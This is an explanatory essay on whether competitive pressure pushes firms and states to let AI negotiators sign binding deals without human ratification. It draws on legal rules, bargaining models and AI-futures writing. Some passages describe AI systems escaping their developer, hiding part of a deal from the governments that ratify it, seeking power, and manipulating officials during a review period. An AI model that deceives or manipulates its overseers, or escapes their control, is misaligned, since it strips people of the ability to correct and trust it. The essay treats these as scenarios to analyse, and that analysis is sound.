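# Whether competition forces rivals to let AI negotiators make binding agreements without human approval

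## What it means to let an AI bind its principal

An AI negotiator is a program that bargains on behalf of someone else, called its principal. The principal might be a person buying a bicycle, a company renewing a supply contract, or a government working out an arms treaty. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) lists Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as already using AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers, at a volume no human team could manage.

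Rival states or blocs may one day have AI systems that can settle an agreement in minutes, while their leaders need weeks to read and approve it. A side that waits for human approval might lose out to one that doesn't. Competition could then push every side into letting AI sign for it, whether or not anyone thought it wise.

An agent binds its principal when it creates obligations that the principal can't drop just because it no longer likes them. Human agents do this through authority, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds. The principal confers actual authority on the agent. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe that the agent has authority, and the outsider reasonably relies on that belief.

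Software is not a legal person, so lawmakers treat what a program does as the act of whoever uses it. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, published a model statute on automated contracting that states may adopt. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it, and the user is responsible for the system's actions even when the outcome is a surprise. An optional article gives some relief where the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect the action. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which is already in force, similarly lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they agreed to. So a firm can often already let its AI sign contracts for it.

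States usually keep a further step, ratification, before a treaty binds them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines ratification as an act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. Here, the word means any human approval, by a firm or a state, after the negotiators have agreed and before the terms bind.

### Four levels of authority

A principal can give an AI a little authority or a lot. At the low end, the AI only advises. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a utilities company whose software identifies contracts worth renewing early and drafts the renewal, and perhaps the covering email. A person then decides whether to send anything to the supplier.

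At the next level of autonomy, the AI bargains but produces only a draft for humans to ratify. Maersk worked this way when Revilla and Saenz wrote. Its system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, and a human expert approved the final agreement. The agreement became as binding as any other contract only after that approval.

A mandate lets an AI bind its principal within limits set in advance. Walmart uses AI to settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval of the result. Consumers are starting to get the same arrangement on a small scale. *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (Wilson, 2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a product, compare the options and complete the purchase within a budget. People still exercise judgement under a mandate, but they do so before the talks, when they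 don't yet know what the other side will offer.

If courts apply the rule on ostensible authority to AI negotiators, a principal might be bound by a deal that broke a limit in the AI's mandate when the other side didn't know about that limit.

Full authority is the power to bind the principal immediately, without later human approval or significant preset limits. Clean examples are hard to find, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close. In December 2025 the company had its model Claude interview 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would like to sell and buy. It then gave each employee a Claude agent with $100 to spend in an office marketplace. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the actual goods.

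The $100 and the instructions from the interviews were both technically mandates, but they left the agents a lot of discretion. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Economists call this agency loss, which is what a principal loses because its negotiator misjudges or disregards what the principal wants. Anthropic said in a footnote that the set-up does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

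*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses another scale, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. Near the top is the "approver", whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. Above that is the "observer", who can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The scale is sensible for coding assistants, but it leaves out what matters most for a negotiator, which is when the deal becomes binding. Pressing the off switch can prevent further agreements but doesn't cancel any the agent has already signed.

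### Approving every offer or only the final text

"Human approval" can mean that a human approves each offer before the AI makes it, or that the human leaves the AI alone until the talks are over and then accepts or refuses the finished text. People who argue about the drawbacks of human approval often have only one of these meanings in mind.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one arrangement has the human approve every offer. Three people trade coloured chips over nine turns, each with private values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposes a swap and the other two accept or decline. A player with the "Advisor" gets a suggested move every turn and can take it, change it or ignore it. A player who hands a turn to the "Delegate" lets the AI make the move, with no veto. Neither arrangement is ratification, in which the AI would play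 all its moves and the human would then accept or reject the result as a whole.

Having a person review every offer takes far more time than having them approve only the final text. Say two AIs exchange 200 offers before they settle, and an official on one side needs ten minutes to review each. That adds more than 33 hours to a negotiation that might otherwise take one. Approving the final text adds a single pause, which need not be longer even if the AIs exchanged 20,000 offers.

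The human's power also depends on what they approve. Someone who approves every offer shapes the deal as it forms, but can also spoil it by blocking a proposal the other side would have gladly accepted. Someone who sees only the final text can either refuse it or reopen the talks by asking for changes. A finding that people make worse offers than their AI is therefore evidence against having them approve each offer, but little evidence against having them approve the final text.

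### What there is to gain from a deal

In Anthropic's marketplace, one employee's agent sold a folding bicycle in need of some repair to another employee's agent for $65. Suppose, using invented figures, that the seller could have got $40 for it at a second-hand shop and the buyer could have found a similar bicycle elsewhere for $90. These are their outside options, meaning what each can expect if they reach no agreement. Any price between $40 and $90 leaves both better off than walking away. The $50 difference is the surplus, which is the total the agreement gives the parties beyond their outside options. A price of $65 splits it evenly, giving each party $25.

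In one of several versions of the marketplace that Anthropic ran in parallel, a weaker model represented the seller and sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. With the invented outside options, the total surplus would still be $50, but the buyer would gain $52 and the seller would be $2 worse off than with no deal, so a seller with the right to ratify would have rejected it.

Outside options can also change while people think. If the second-hand shop closes for good on Friday, the seller has nothing to fall back on, and a buyer who can wait until Saturday is in a much stronger bargaining position. The buyer might also find another bicycle in the meantime, leaving no deal to approve.

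### The value handshake

Some writers on advanced AI expect a far more drastic kind of bargain, the value handshake, in which rival AIs merge into, or are replaced by, one system that pursues a weighted compromise of their goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, sketched two AIs building a third and handing it all their assets. The blogger Scott Alexander turned the idea into a story in his 2018 essay *The Hour I First Believed*, in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong. He published the essay on April Fool's Day, which gave him some deniability, but a reader whose notes appear on Issawiki under the same title accepts its account of value handshakes as basically accurate.

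In the story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, the loser might be wiped out, and both would have to divert resources from paperclips and thumbtacks to weapons. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could destroy it, and the loser might even wreck the universe out of spite or strategy. Fighting would also be rather pointless because both AIs can predict the odds beforehand. So if they agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, they can both replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

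The bicycle example also applies here, with war as the outside option. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of all usable matter, leaving 80 of every 100 units. The paperclip AI can then expect 60% of those 80, or 48, and the thumbtack AI can expect 32. The merger gives them 60 and 40. The surplus is the 20 units that war would have destroyed.

The AIs could also sign a treaty and divide the universe between them. Alexander thinks merging would be better, because some materials may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a merged system can put each to its best use without trading. It would also present a united front against threats.

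A "weighted compromise" doesn't necessarily divide matter in proportion to the weights, though. Let *p* be the share of matter that becomes paperclips and *t* the share that becomes thumbtacks, so that *p* + *t* = 1. A successor that maximises 0.6*p* + 0.4*t* will make no thumbtacks, since every unit it switches from thumbtacks to paperclips raises the total. To get a 60–40 mix, the formula needs diminishing returns. Maximising 0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log *t*, which uses the same weights, gives *p* = 0.6.

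A principal would want to catch that sort of error before signing, and it makes the value handshake the hardest case for anyone who thinks human approval can be skipped. A company with a bad supply contract can wait for it to expire, or break it and pay damages. After a value handshake, the original AIs no longer exist in their old form, and their successor holds everything they had. The successor exists to carry out the bargain, so it has no reason to reopen it. Unless the parties included a way to reverse the deal, there may be nobody left who can undo it.

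The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a similar deal among three AIs in 2027. Elara-3 works for the United States, Deep-2 nominally works for China, and Agent-4 has escaped its developer. They agree to divide outer space, with half for Deep-2 and a quarter each for Agent-4 and Elara-3, and they design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce the split. This is less than a full value handshake, because each AI keeps pursuing its own goals. But Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and nobody revisits the terms.

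Humans still give some approval in this story. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides to go along with it. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their host governments only about the arms control treaty that comes with the deal, and those governments back it without knowing about the division of space, in which humanity permanently loses three-quarters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the sequence of events a bit too fast and optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The story illustrates how people can ratify a text that leaves out the most important part of a deal, though it can't show how likely any of this is.

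### Two blocs and thirty days

We can compare the arguments using a simpler example, in which two blocs of states, roughly equal in strength, each have an AI negotiator, and the two AIs can settle terms in an hour. The fast bloc has given its AI full authority, so it is committed as soon as its AI agrees. The ratifying bloc lets its AI bargain just as freely but requires 30 days for human ratification. Its officials review only the final text, not individual offers, and then accept or refuse it. This 30-day approval window is 720 times as long as the talks.

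The blocs could be bargaining over anything from fishing quotas to a value handshake. Some other states also have AIs that can sign at once, so the fast bloc can make deals with them during the 30 days.

Does the ratifying bloc gain less, or end up less secure, than if it had given its AI full authority too? If so, is the loss big enough to force it to grant that authority?

On one view, slow approval puts a bloc at a disadvantage. While its officials read, the fast bloc signs with others and builds on what it gains, perhaps until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control whatever anyone else does. Others think the delay does little harm, because 30 days is short compared with the life of most agreements and nearly all of the surplus will still be there at the end. The AIs may also be able to write approval into the agreement, settling in an hour on terms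 that include the 30-day wait and protect both sides during it. An old idea in bargaining theory holds that required approval strengthens a negotiator, since an AI whose humans are known to refuse poor deals can hold out for a better one.

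## The view that slow human approval loses ground to faster rivals

People who hold this view think a bloc that requires human approval starts losing ground as soon as the AIs finish negotiating. They argue that being able to agree quickly and reliably is a source of power, and that a party that insists on human control can't enter some agreements at all. In their view, good terms are available only for a while, and fast parties can settle with each other and leave the slow one out instead of waiting for it. Critics have replied to each of these arguments, some of which are much stronger than others.

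### An AI that humans can override

Dai, who sketched merging AIs in 2008, returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Cooperation is expensive for humans. Large companies spend a lot to stop employees from shirking, and states spend far more guarding against each other. AIs that could rely on each other's commitments would avoid much of this spending and could put the savings into whatever they were competing for. Dai suggests, for example, that they might combine their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each AI ranks outcomes, and then act as a single agent.

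Many safety researchers want advanced AI to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut down or change both the AI and any successors it builds. Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way. If the two blocs' AIs merged and the ratifying bloc's leaders kept their off switch, they could shut down a system that holds both blocs' assets. The fast bloc would be foolish to agree to that. So a clever, well-behaved AI could still lose to less controllable rivals because nobody would merge with it.

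Some commenters on the post doubted that AIs will have explicit utility functions to combine, since a neural network's values may be spread through it in a form that nobody can write down. Dai answered that merging was only an example, and that the AIs might not need explicit utility functions. They might isolate the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and optimise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai expected AIs that couldn't do even that to lose out to others that could.

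Another commenter thought that bargaining would stay hard. Two children fighting over a toy would both be better off sharing it, but they still have to agree on who gets it first, and AIs would have the same trouble dividing the gains from a merger. Dai thought that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Suppose everyone knows that country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if B wins the roll and nothing binds A to the result, A can still attack. B's chance of being conquered then rises to 99%, because B has to win both the roll and the war to stay independent.

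AIs may not be better than people at binding themselves. One commenter pointed out that humans have bodies, which makes it hard to hide from the government after breaking a promise. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world might escape more easily. AIs may also differ from each other more than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Dai answered more generally that designers can search a much wider range of minds than evolution could, that some of those minds will be better than humans at coordinating, and that competition will favour them. That seems plausible to me only as a tendency.

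 It gives no idea of how large the advantage would be or when it would arrive.

Corrigibility also differs from ratification, because an off switch is a standing power, while officials who ratify a text decide once. On day 30 the ratifying bloc's leaders could approve a merger that gives up their off switch, after which their AI would be as good a partner as any other. Dai's argument therefore counts heavily against a bloc that wants to keep control after signing, but it counts against the 30-day wait only if potential partners are unwilling to wait that long.

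Dai's follow-up, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), argues that AIs can coordinate easily without merging their utility functions, for example if they are copies of one AI that are all corrigible to the same person. Those copies could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. A bloc could therefore keep humans in charge internally and still be very well coordinated. This narrows the problem to dealings between blocs, whose AIs answer to different people.

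### Wanting to decide later

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from a more hopeful view. He would like AIs to do the competing, earning money and if necessary fighting wars, while the people they work for take their time deciding what they want. This only works if those people lose little by waiting. According to Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, for any strategy that an AI with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans would need an analogous strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for.

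If such AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, the humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. If each group acquires influence as effectively as the AIs do, humans should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano takes this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The argument is most plausible for ordinary resources, since a human's AI can copy a money-making plan exactly and pay the proceeds into a different bank account.

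A ratifying bloc wants to match whatever the fast bloc does while its officials keep the final decision. If the strategy-stealing assumption held perfectly, it could do so without any disadvantage.

Christiano thinks the assumption is a plausible default, but he lists eleven ways it could fail. The ninth is that actors with explicit values may find it easier to form coalitions. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks can already calculate what a joint plan is worth to each. Two groups of humans who haven't decided what they want can't make that calculation, so they may still be negotiating after the AIs have formed a coalition.

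He suggests two ways around this. The undecided groups could pool their influence and hold a fair lottery for control of it, which they can enter without knowing their own values. Or they could divide everything equally and bargain once they know what they want. Equal division is somewhat wasteful in the meantime, because each group may hold resources that suit the other better, but later trades can recover much of the loss.

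Dai wasn't convinced by Christiano's reply. In a comment on the post, Dai noted that the economist Robin Hanson thinks governance is hard, which would count against the reply because somebody has to make the loser of a lottery accept the result, as in the example of the ten-sided die. But if deals are hard to enforce, the AIs with explicit values will also struggle to hold their coalition together, and the undecided humans have less to fear from it.

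Lotteries and equal shares help parties that don't yet know what they want, but neither solves a ratifying bloc's problem. Even if the bloc knows what it wants, its AI can't commit it to anything, including a lottery, for 30 days. At best, the bloc can hope that a text as simple as "we each take half" will need much less reading.

Dai raised a related worry about requiring humans to understand a strategy before their AI can use it. Some valuable resources are hard to recognise early on, such as a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that a person who knows this can tell the AI to gather whatever competitors are gathering. Dai answered with the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. The human can see that the opponent is taking better positions but can't do anything about it without handing every move to an AI that plays purely to win.

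The ratifying bloc lets its AI make every move, so the chess example counts mainly against having officials approve each offer. The bloc's officials might reject a brilliant treaty because they don't understand it, but the cause would be their judgement rather than the delay.

### When the chance to agree passes

Christiano has also imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who start talking before either knows who will end up more powerful. They talk at a slow pace that suits them, while the competition between them runs as fast as it can. One of them clearly wins before they reach an agreement. Both would have preferred to promise early on to treat each other with respect, but the winner no longer has any reason to do so.

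Rushing is unattractive because a precise agreement made in haste may be far from what Alice and Bob would have chosen with more time. Christiano suggests that they could instead quickly agree on something minimal, such as avoiding news of the competition until they have settled, or dividing things later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to before learning that news. He calls such ideas pretty weird and has no settled solution. A government would find it hard to keep its officials from learning about a rival's progress for 30 days.

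Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical example of the same problem. The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources, and one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will drop to 1. Or they can sign a deal now and take 5,000 each.

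Both sides have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In base 10, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so a side with a probability *p* of winning expects a utility of 4*p*. The guaranteed amount with the same utility is 10 to the power 4*p*. At even odds, each side's outside option is therefore worth 100 units, and an equal split gives each side 50 times as much.

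The two outside options add up to 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Christiano's lottery would do badly here because a fair draw for all 10,000 units is almost the same gamble as the race, so it too would be worth about 100 units to each side.

An equal split would suit both sides at even odds, but a side whose chance of winning reaches about 92% will no longer accept one. At 95%, the leader values the race at about 6,310 units and will refuse anything less, while the side that is behind would accept anything above 1.6 units.

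The loss from a 30-day wait depends on how far the odds move in that time. The table below applies Forethought's formula, starting from even odds. It also assumes that either side is equally likely to pull ahead and that the two always share the surplus evenly. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that each side would value as much as waiting. Figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Odds after the wait | Surplus left to share | Worth of waiting to each side |
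|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 60–40 | 9,710 | 5,000 |
| 90–10 | 6,020 | 4,590 |
| 95–5 | 3,690 | 3,880 |
| 99–1 | 880 | 2,050 |
| One side has won | None | 100 |

Each side loses almost nothing if the shift is to 60–40. Even with a shift to 90–10, each loses less than a tenth of what it would have had. Losses become heavy only when the wait nearly decides the race, and enormous if it decides the race completely.

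Forethought also proves that the surplus shrinks on average from any starting point, even if one side is already well ahead. Rational forecasters can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have moved it. Odds of 80%, for example, might move to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus at 80% is about 8,410 units. It would rise by about 940 if the odds fell to 70% and drop by about 2,390 if they rose to 90%. A move away from even odds always reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

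But the loss doesn't fall equally on both sides. If they share the surplus evenly in this example, the leader could have about 5,790 units today but values waiting at about 6,090, while the side behind could have about 4,210 today but values waiting at only 3,760. Forethought also concludes, in general terms, that the side behind should want to sign early while the leader has some reason to hold out. Since waiting shrinks the total, the side behind can offer the leader a larger share to sign now, and both will do better than if they waited.

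The claim that slow human approval puts a bloc at a disadvantage holds only if the bloc requiring it is already behind. If that bloc is ahead, it might even gain from its own slowness. A bloc that is behind is in real trouble, because it needs to make a generous offer to get an early deal, and its AI cannot make that offer binding.

The result also depends heavily on how much the parties dislike risk. If utility rose in proportion to resources, a 50% chance of 10,000 units would be worth 5,000, and an equal split would be no improvement. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible might value resources this way. Governments probably wouldn't, since losing nearly everything would hurt them much more than winning twice as much would help.

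An early signature is also worth little if one side later breaks the deal. Once a side is confident it could take nearly everything by doing so, threats of sanctions or a bad reputation won't deter it. Forethought considers several remedies, including keeping the two sides growing at the same pace so that each can punish small breaches, and building AI systems that enforce the terms even against their owners. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of these would work, though more hopeful than not. When the odds move faster, a bloc gains more by signing on day one, but the winner is also less likely to still be honouring the deal on day 60.

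Parties that sign early can also end up with bad deals. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money. A month to think might have helped them a great deal.

### Settling without the slow party

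When only two blocs are negotiating, a 30-day wait for approval holds up both of them, because the fast bloc can't sign a treaty without the slow one. If there are third parties, the fast bloc can use the 30 days to negotiate with them.

Suppose a smaller state controls an important strait and will sell priority passage to only one of two rival blocs. The bloc that requires human approval makes the better offer through its AI, but the seller would have to wait a month for officials to decide, and they might refuse. The other bloc's AI offers less, but its offer becomes binding within the hour. A cautious seller may well take the lower price. The first bloc then loses the passage to its main rival and enters its next negotiation with a worse alternative if talks fail.

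The effect can build up, because each state that signs with the fast bloc makes membership more useful and leaves fewer partners for states outside it. By day 30 the members may have shared out the best terms among themselves, so that the ratifying bloc can still join but only on the terms that are left.

This exclusion argument is the strongest part of the case because it explains why the slow party in particular should lose. It applies only to some kinds of deals, though. The fast states can form an alliance, or sell each other scarce computer chips, without the ratifying bloc. But they can't usefully limit fishing without a bloc that has half the boats, and an arms treaty that excludes their strongest rival would be worse for them than having no treaty. For agreements like these, they have to wait for the slow party to ratify.

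One commenter on Dai's 2019 post drew a parallel with European colonialism. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided up Africa with little fighting among themselves. A local leader who expected the rules that Europeans applied to each other to protect him would have been disastrously wrong. Dai had made a similar point in response to Hanson, who thought humans could live comfortably off their property in a world run by robots, provided the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they used with humans. Dai replied that if AIs can merge, they won't need those laws among themselves. But the Europeans also had better weapons than the Africans, so the colonial comparison is weak evidence of what quick agreement would achieve between equals.

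In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that competition will push humans out of decisions throughout the economy and the state, even if no AI plots to take power. AIs will come to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so a company that keeps strict human oversight will fall behind and may eventually fail. Governments will face the same pressure from other governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentives to adopt AI early to be especially strong in military applications, economic planning and diplomatic strategy.

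Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the loss of human approval and pass laws to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing humans can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A state that requires humans to ratify every treaty might therefore find its own largest companies campaigning against the rule. However, this argument is based on incentives and doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage it is to keep humans involved. The disadvantage could ruin a trading firm but hardly matter to a ministry that negotiates one fishing treaty a year.

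Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the whole account is too deterministic. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and it leaves out reactions that would slow the process. In this account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to upheaval. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. If an AI signed a disastrous treaty, for instance, voters might replace the government with a party that promised to bring back ratification.

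Jedlička also stresses that people act on their beliefs, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if every government expects its rivals to drop human ratification, each has a reason to drop it first, even if waiting 30 days would have done very little harm. Predicting this outcome could therefore help cause it, which is a good reason not to treat the argument as a neutral forecast. But that doesn't help a single bloc whose rivals have already decided to drop ratification, and public opposition that takes years to form would be too slow to affect deals made in an hour.

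How much this matters depends on how much can happen in 30 days. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), assumes that a great deal can. By September 2027, an American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human thinking speed. At that speed, a 30-day approval window would cover slightly more than four years of AI work.

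The scenario also shows how quickly the odds between rivals could shift. A month earlier, AI has sped up American research on algorithms by a factor of 25 and Chinese research by a factor of 10. At those rates, the Americans would make about 25 months of ordinary progress during the approval window and the Chinese about 10. China would like an arms control treaty at this point, but its overtures to American diplomats fail. Forethought's model predicts that the side that is behind will be eager for a deal. It does not predict that the overtures will fail, because that side could offer the leader a larger share to sign at once.

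These speeds are assumptions in a story, and they apply to research done by software. Even there, Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect everything to speed up equally. In June of the story, a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast, because the supply of computing power still grows at its normal rate. Much of a bloc's strength also lies in its factories, ports and armies, and faster thinking wouldn't speed up shipbuilding by the same amount.

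## The view that the delay is affordable

People who think a bloc can tolerate the delay accept that waiting does some harm, but they distinguish shared delays from relative ones. If both blocs get the benefits of a treaty 30 days late, the delay is shared, because each loses a month of benefits and neither gains on the other. A delay is relative when one bloc's position worsens while its officials read the treaty, and the other bloc may welcome that.

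A fishing treaty could involve both. While the ratifying bloc considers the quotas, everyone keeps overfishing and there are fewer fish left to share. If the fast bloc also launches 50 new trawlers that month and then demands a quota to match, the ratifying bloc has lost something to its rival as well.

### A month out of billions of years

Shared delay looks most wasteful when the stakes are largest. The AIs in a value handshake might be deciding what happens to whole galaxies, which would sit idle during the delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains ten trillion stars and that each could support about 10 billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, by a cautious estimate. If people could live as software on computers powered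 by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

At ten trillion lives a second, a 30-day wait for officials' approval would lose about 26 quintillion lives. Bostrom still puts safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices can realistically shift the date of settlement by only years or decades. Whether settlement happens at all therefore matters far more than when. He estimates that it would be worth waiting more than 10 million years to cut existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point, since 1% of even one billion years is 10 million years.

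By the same calculation, a 30-day wait is worthwhile if human review cuts that risk by about one in 12 billion. Officials would need only a very small chance of catching a disastrous clause, such as the formula that was meant to give a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks but gives only paperclips. But the month would be wasted if they simply signed whatever their AI put in front of them.

The expansion of the universe allows a separate check on how much a delay would lose. Each year, some distant galaxies move beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the edge of the reachable region 16.5 billion light years away. This radius shrinks by about one light year per year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each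 year, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives the annual loss as about one part in five billion and sees no need for a desperate rush. A 30-day delay would lose about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy.

These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that this isn't settled, and that the limits might not apply if the expansion doesn't accelerate.

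Christiano similarly guessed in an online discussion that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the value. He thought speed might matter more at the start if nearby stars belong to whoever gets there first, though he expected people to abandon that rule before they set out. Under such a rule, a bloc that launched late would lose stars to its rival, even though the universe as a whole would lose almost nothing.

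People who will die during the wait have a better reason to object. About five million people die worldwide every 30 days. If the agreement would have given some of them a life-saving treatment, they die because of the delay, and the number of galaxies still within reach doesn't make up for that. Bostrom accepts that the argument changes for anyone with a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist but not to people who merely could have existed. Someone with that view must weigh the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most governments probably lean toward this view, since their voters are alive now.

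A government might also care more about the near future. If it discounts future benefits by 3% a year, a 30-day delay reduces the agreement's value by about a quarter of 1%. That is more than a hundred million times Ord's fraction, but it's still a small loss in exchange for a chance to reject a bad treaty.

The delays add up when agreements have to follow one another. If the blocs can't discuss limits on AI chips until they have ratified a treaty on inspections, the 30 days one bloc takes to ratify hold up both the treaty and the chip talks. Ratifying twelve such treaties in a row would take almost a year.

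### A month between rivals

None of this helps a bloc that is losing ground to a rival. For that case, we can return to Forethought's example, in which a side with probability *p* of winning the 10,000 units values the race as much as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units.

Suppose the blocs start with equal chances of winning, and the fast bloc's chance rises to 55% during the 30 days. The least it will accept rises from 100 units to about 158, while the ratifying bloc's minimum falls from 100 to about 63. If they share the surplus evenly, the ratifying bloc gets 4,952 units instead of 5,000, a loss of slightly less than 1%. If the odds had moved equally in its favor, it would have gained 48 units.

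The next table shows what happens if the ratifying bloc falls further behind. It uses the same formula and an even split of the surplus.

| Ratifying bloc's chance of winning | Least the fast bloc will accept | What the ratifying bloc gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 45% | 158 | 4,952 |
| 40% | 251 | 4,894 |
| 30% | 631 | 4,692 |
| 20% | 1,585 | 4,211 |
| 10% | 3,981 | 3,011 |
| 5% | 6,310 | 1,846 |

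The ratifying bloc's loss depends on where its odds start as well as on how far they move. It loses 48 units if its odds slip from 50% to 45%, but 1,165 units, more than a third of what it would have had, if they slip from 10% to 5%. A month's delay therefore does little harm to a bloc that is roughly level with its rival, but can do great harm to one that is already far behind.

The losses near the top of the table would be larger if the two sides disliked risk less. If they valued resources in proportion to the amount, the ratifying bloc would lose about 500 units by slipping from 50% to 45%. Its rivals may also know that it always waits. If waiting tends to hurt it, they will allow for that from the start, and the bloc will enter the talks with worse odds than its strength would suggest.

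### Letting AIs compete while people decide

How much the odds change depends partly on what the ratifying bloc does while its officials review an agreement. Christiano would like to "decouple" deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means people working out what they want, learning about the world and settling their disagreements. Rivals could pause the competition until they had finished deliberating, but they would have to stop even ordinary economic growth if it might give one of them an advantage, which Christiano calls a tall order.

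His alternative is to let AIs compete on people's behalf, as in the strategy-stealing assumption, and also keep those people safe. People's own efforts would eventually contribute so little that they could spend their time deliberating without falling behind.

The ratifying bloc can do this on a small scale by delaying only the signature. During the 30 days, its AIs can keep running laboratories and ports, and even draft agreements with other states. This would put the bloc at much less of a disadvantage than stopping work until the officials have decided, which would amount to a pause that only one side observes.

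The plan fails if the AIs don't do what their principals want. In Christiano's worst case, the best way to compete is to build AIs that seek power for themselves, and people find their own AI has become one of their competitors. It would then make little difference how long the officials took over the treaty.

Even with trustworthy AIs, Christiano sees a serious problem with persuasion, because it is part of both deliberation and competition. People need to talk to each other to make up their minds, but anyone they talk to can leave out inconvenient facts or play on their fears. In our example, the fast bloc's AI would have 30 days to work on the officials who must ratify. It might tell the fishing ministry that the treaty protects its boats and the environment ministry that the treaty would scrap them. A longer window gives honest officials more time to notice this, but also gives the AI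 more time to learn what persuades them.

Rivals could avoid manipulation by deliberating separately, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and either might become hostile before they met again. They could also promise not to manipulate each other. Christiano expects all this to be messy and doesn't have a clean solution.

He also admits that competition can be useful because it punishes foolishness. Communities with more accurate views would normally overtake one whose bad habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions about how to use its resources. But if AIs protect that community's share, it can keep wasting it indefinitely. A bloc whose officials never open the treaty might likewise do as well as one whose officials read every clause. Christiano finds this a bit scary, but on balance he still favours decoupling.

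Decoupling also doesn't solve the problem that Alice and Bob had, when one of them won before they could agree. Another commenter asked Christiano how deliberation by ordinary humans could possibly keep up. He replied that he had been imagining ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and that this might not be realistic. His best guess, which he didn't think very likely, was that agreements made at high speed would first protect people from a huge competitive loss, and only then would many of them take years or decades to decide what they wanted.

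This is a problem for anyone who cites decoupling to defend ratification. If slow deliberation is safe only under an agreement made quickly, somebody needs the authority to make that agreement, even if it only covers the interim. But a bloc that wants 30 days to read a treaty needs far less protection than people who want a generation to deliberate.

### How fast positions shift now

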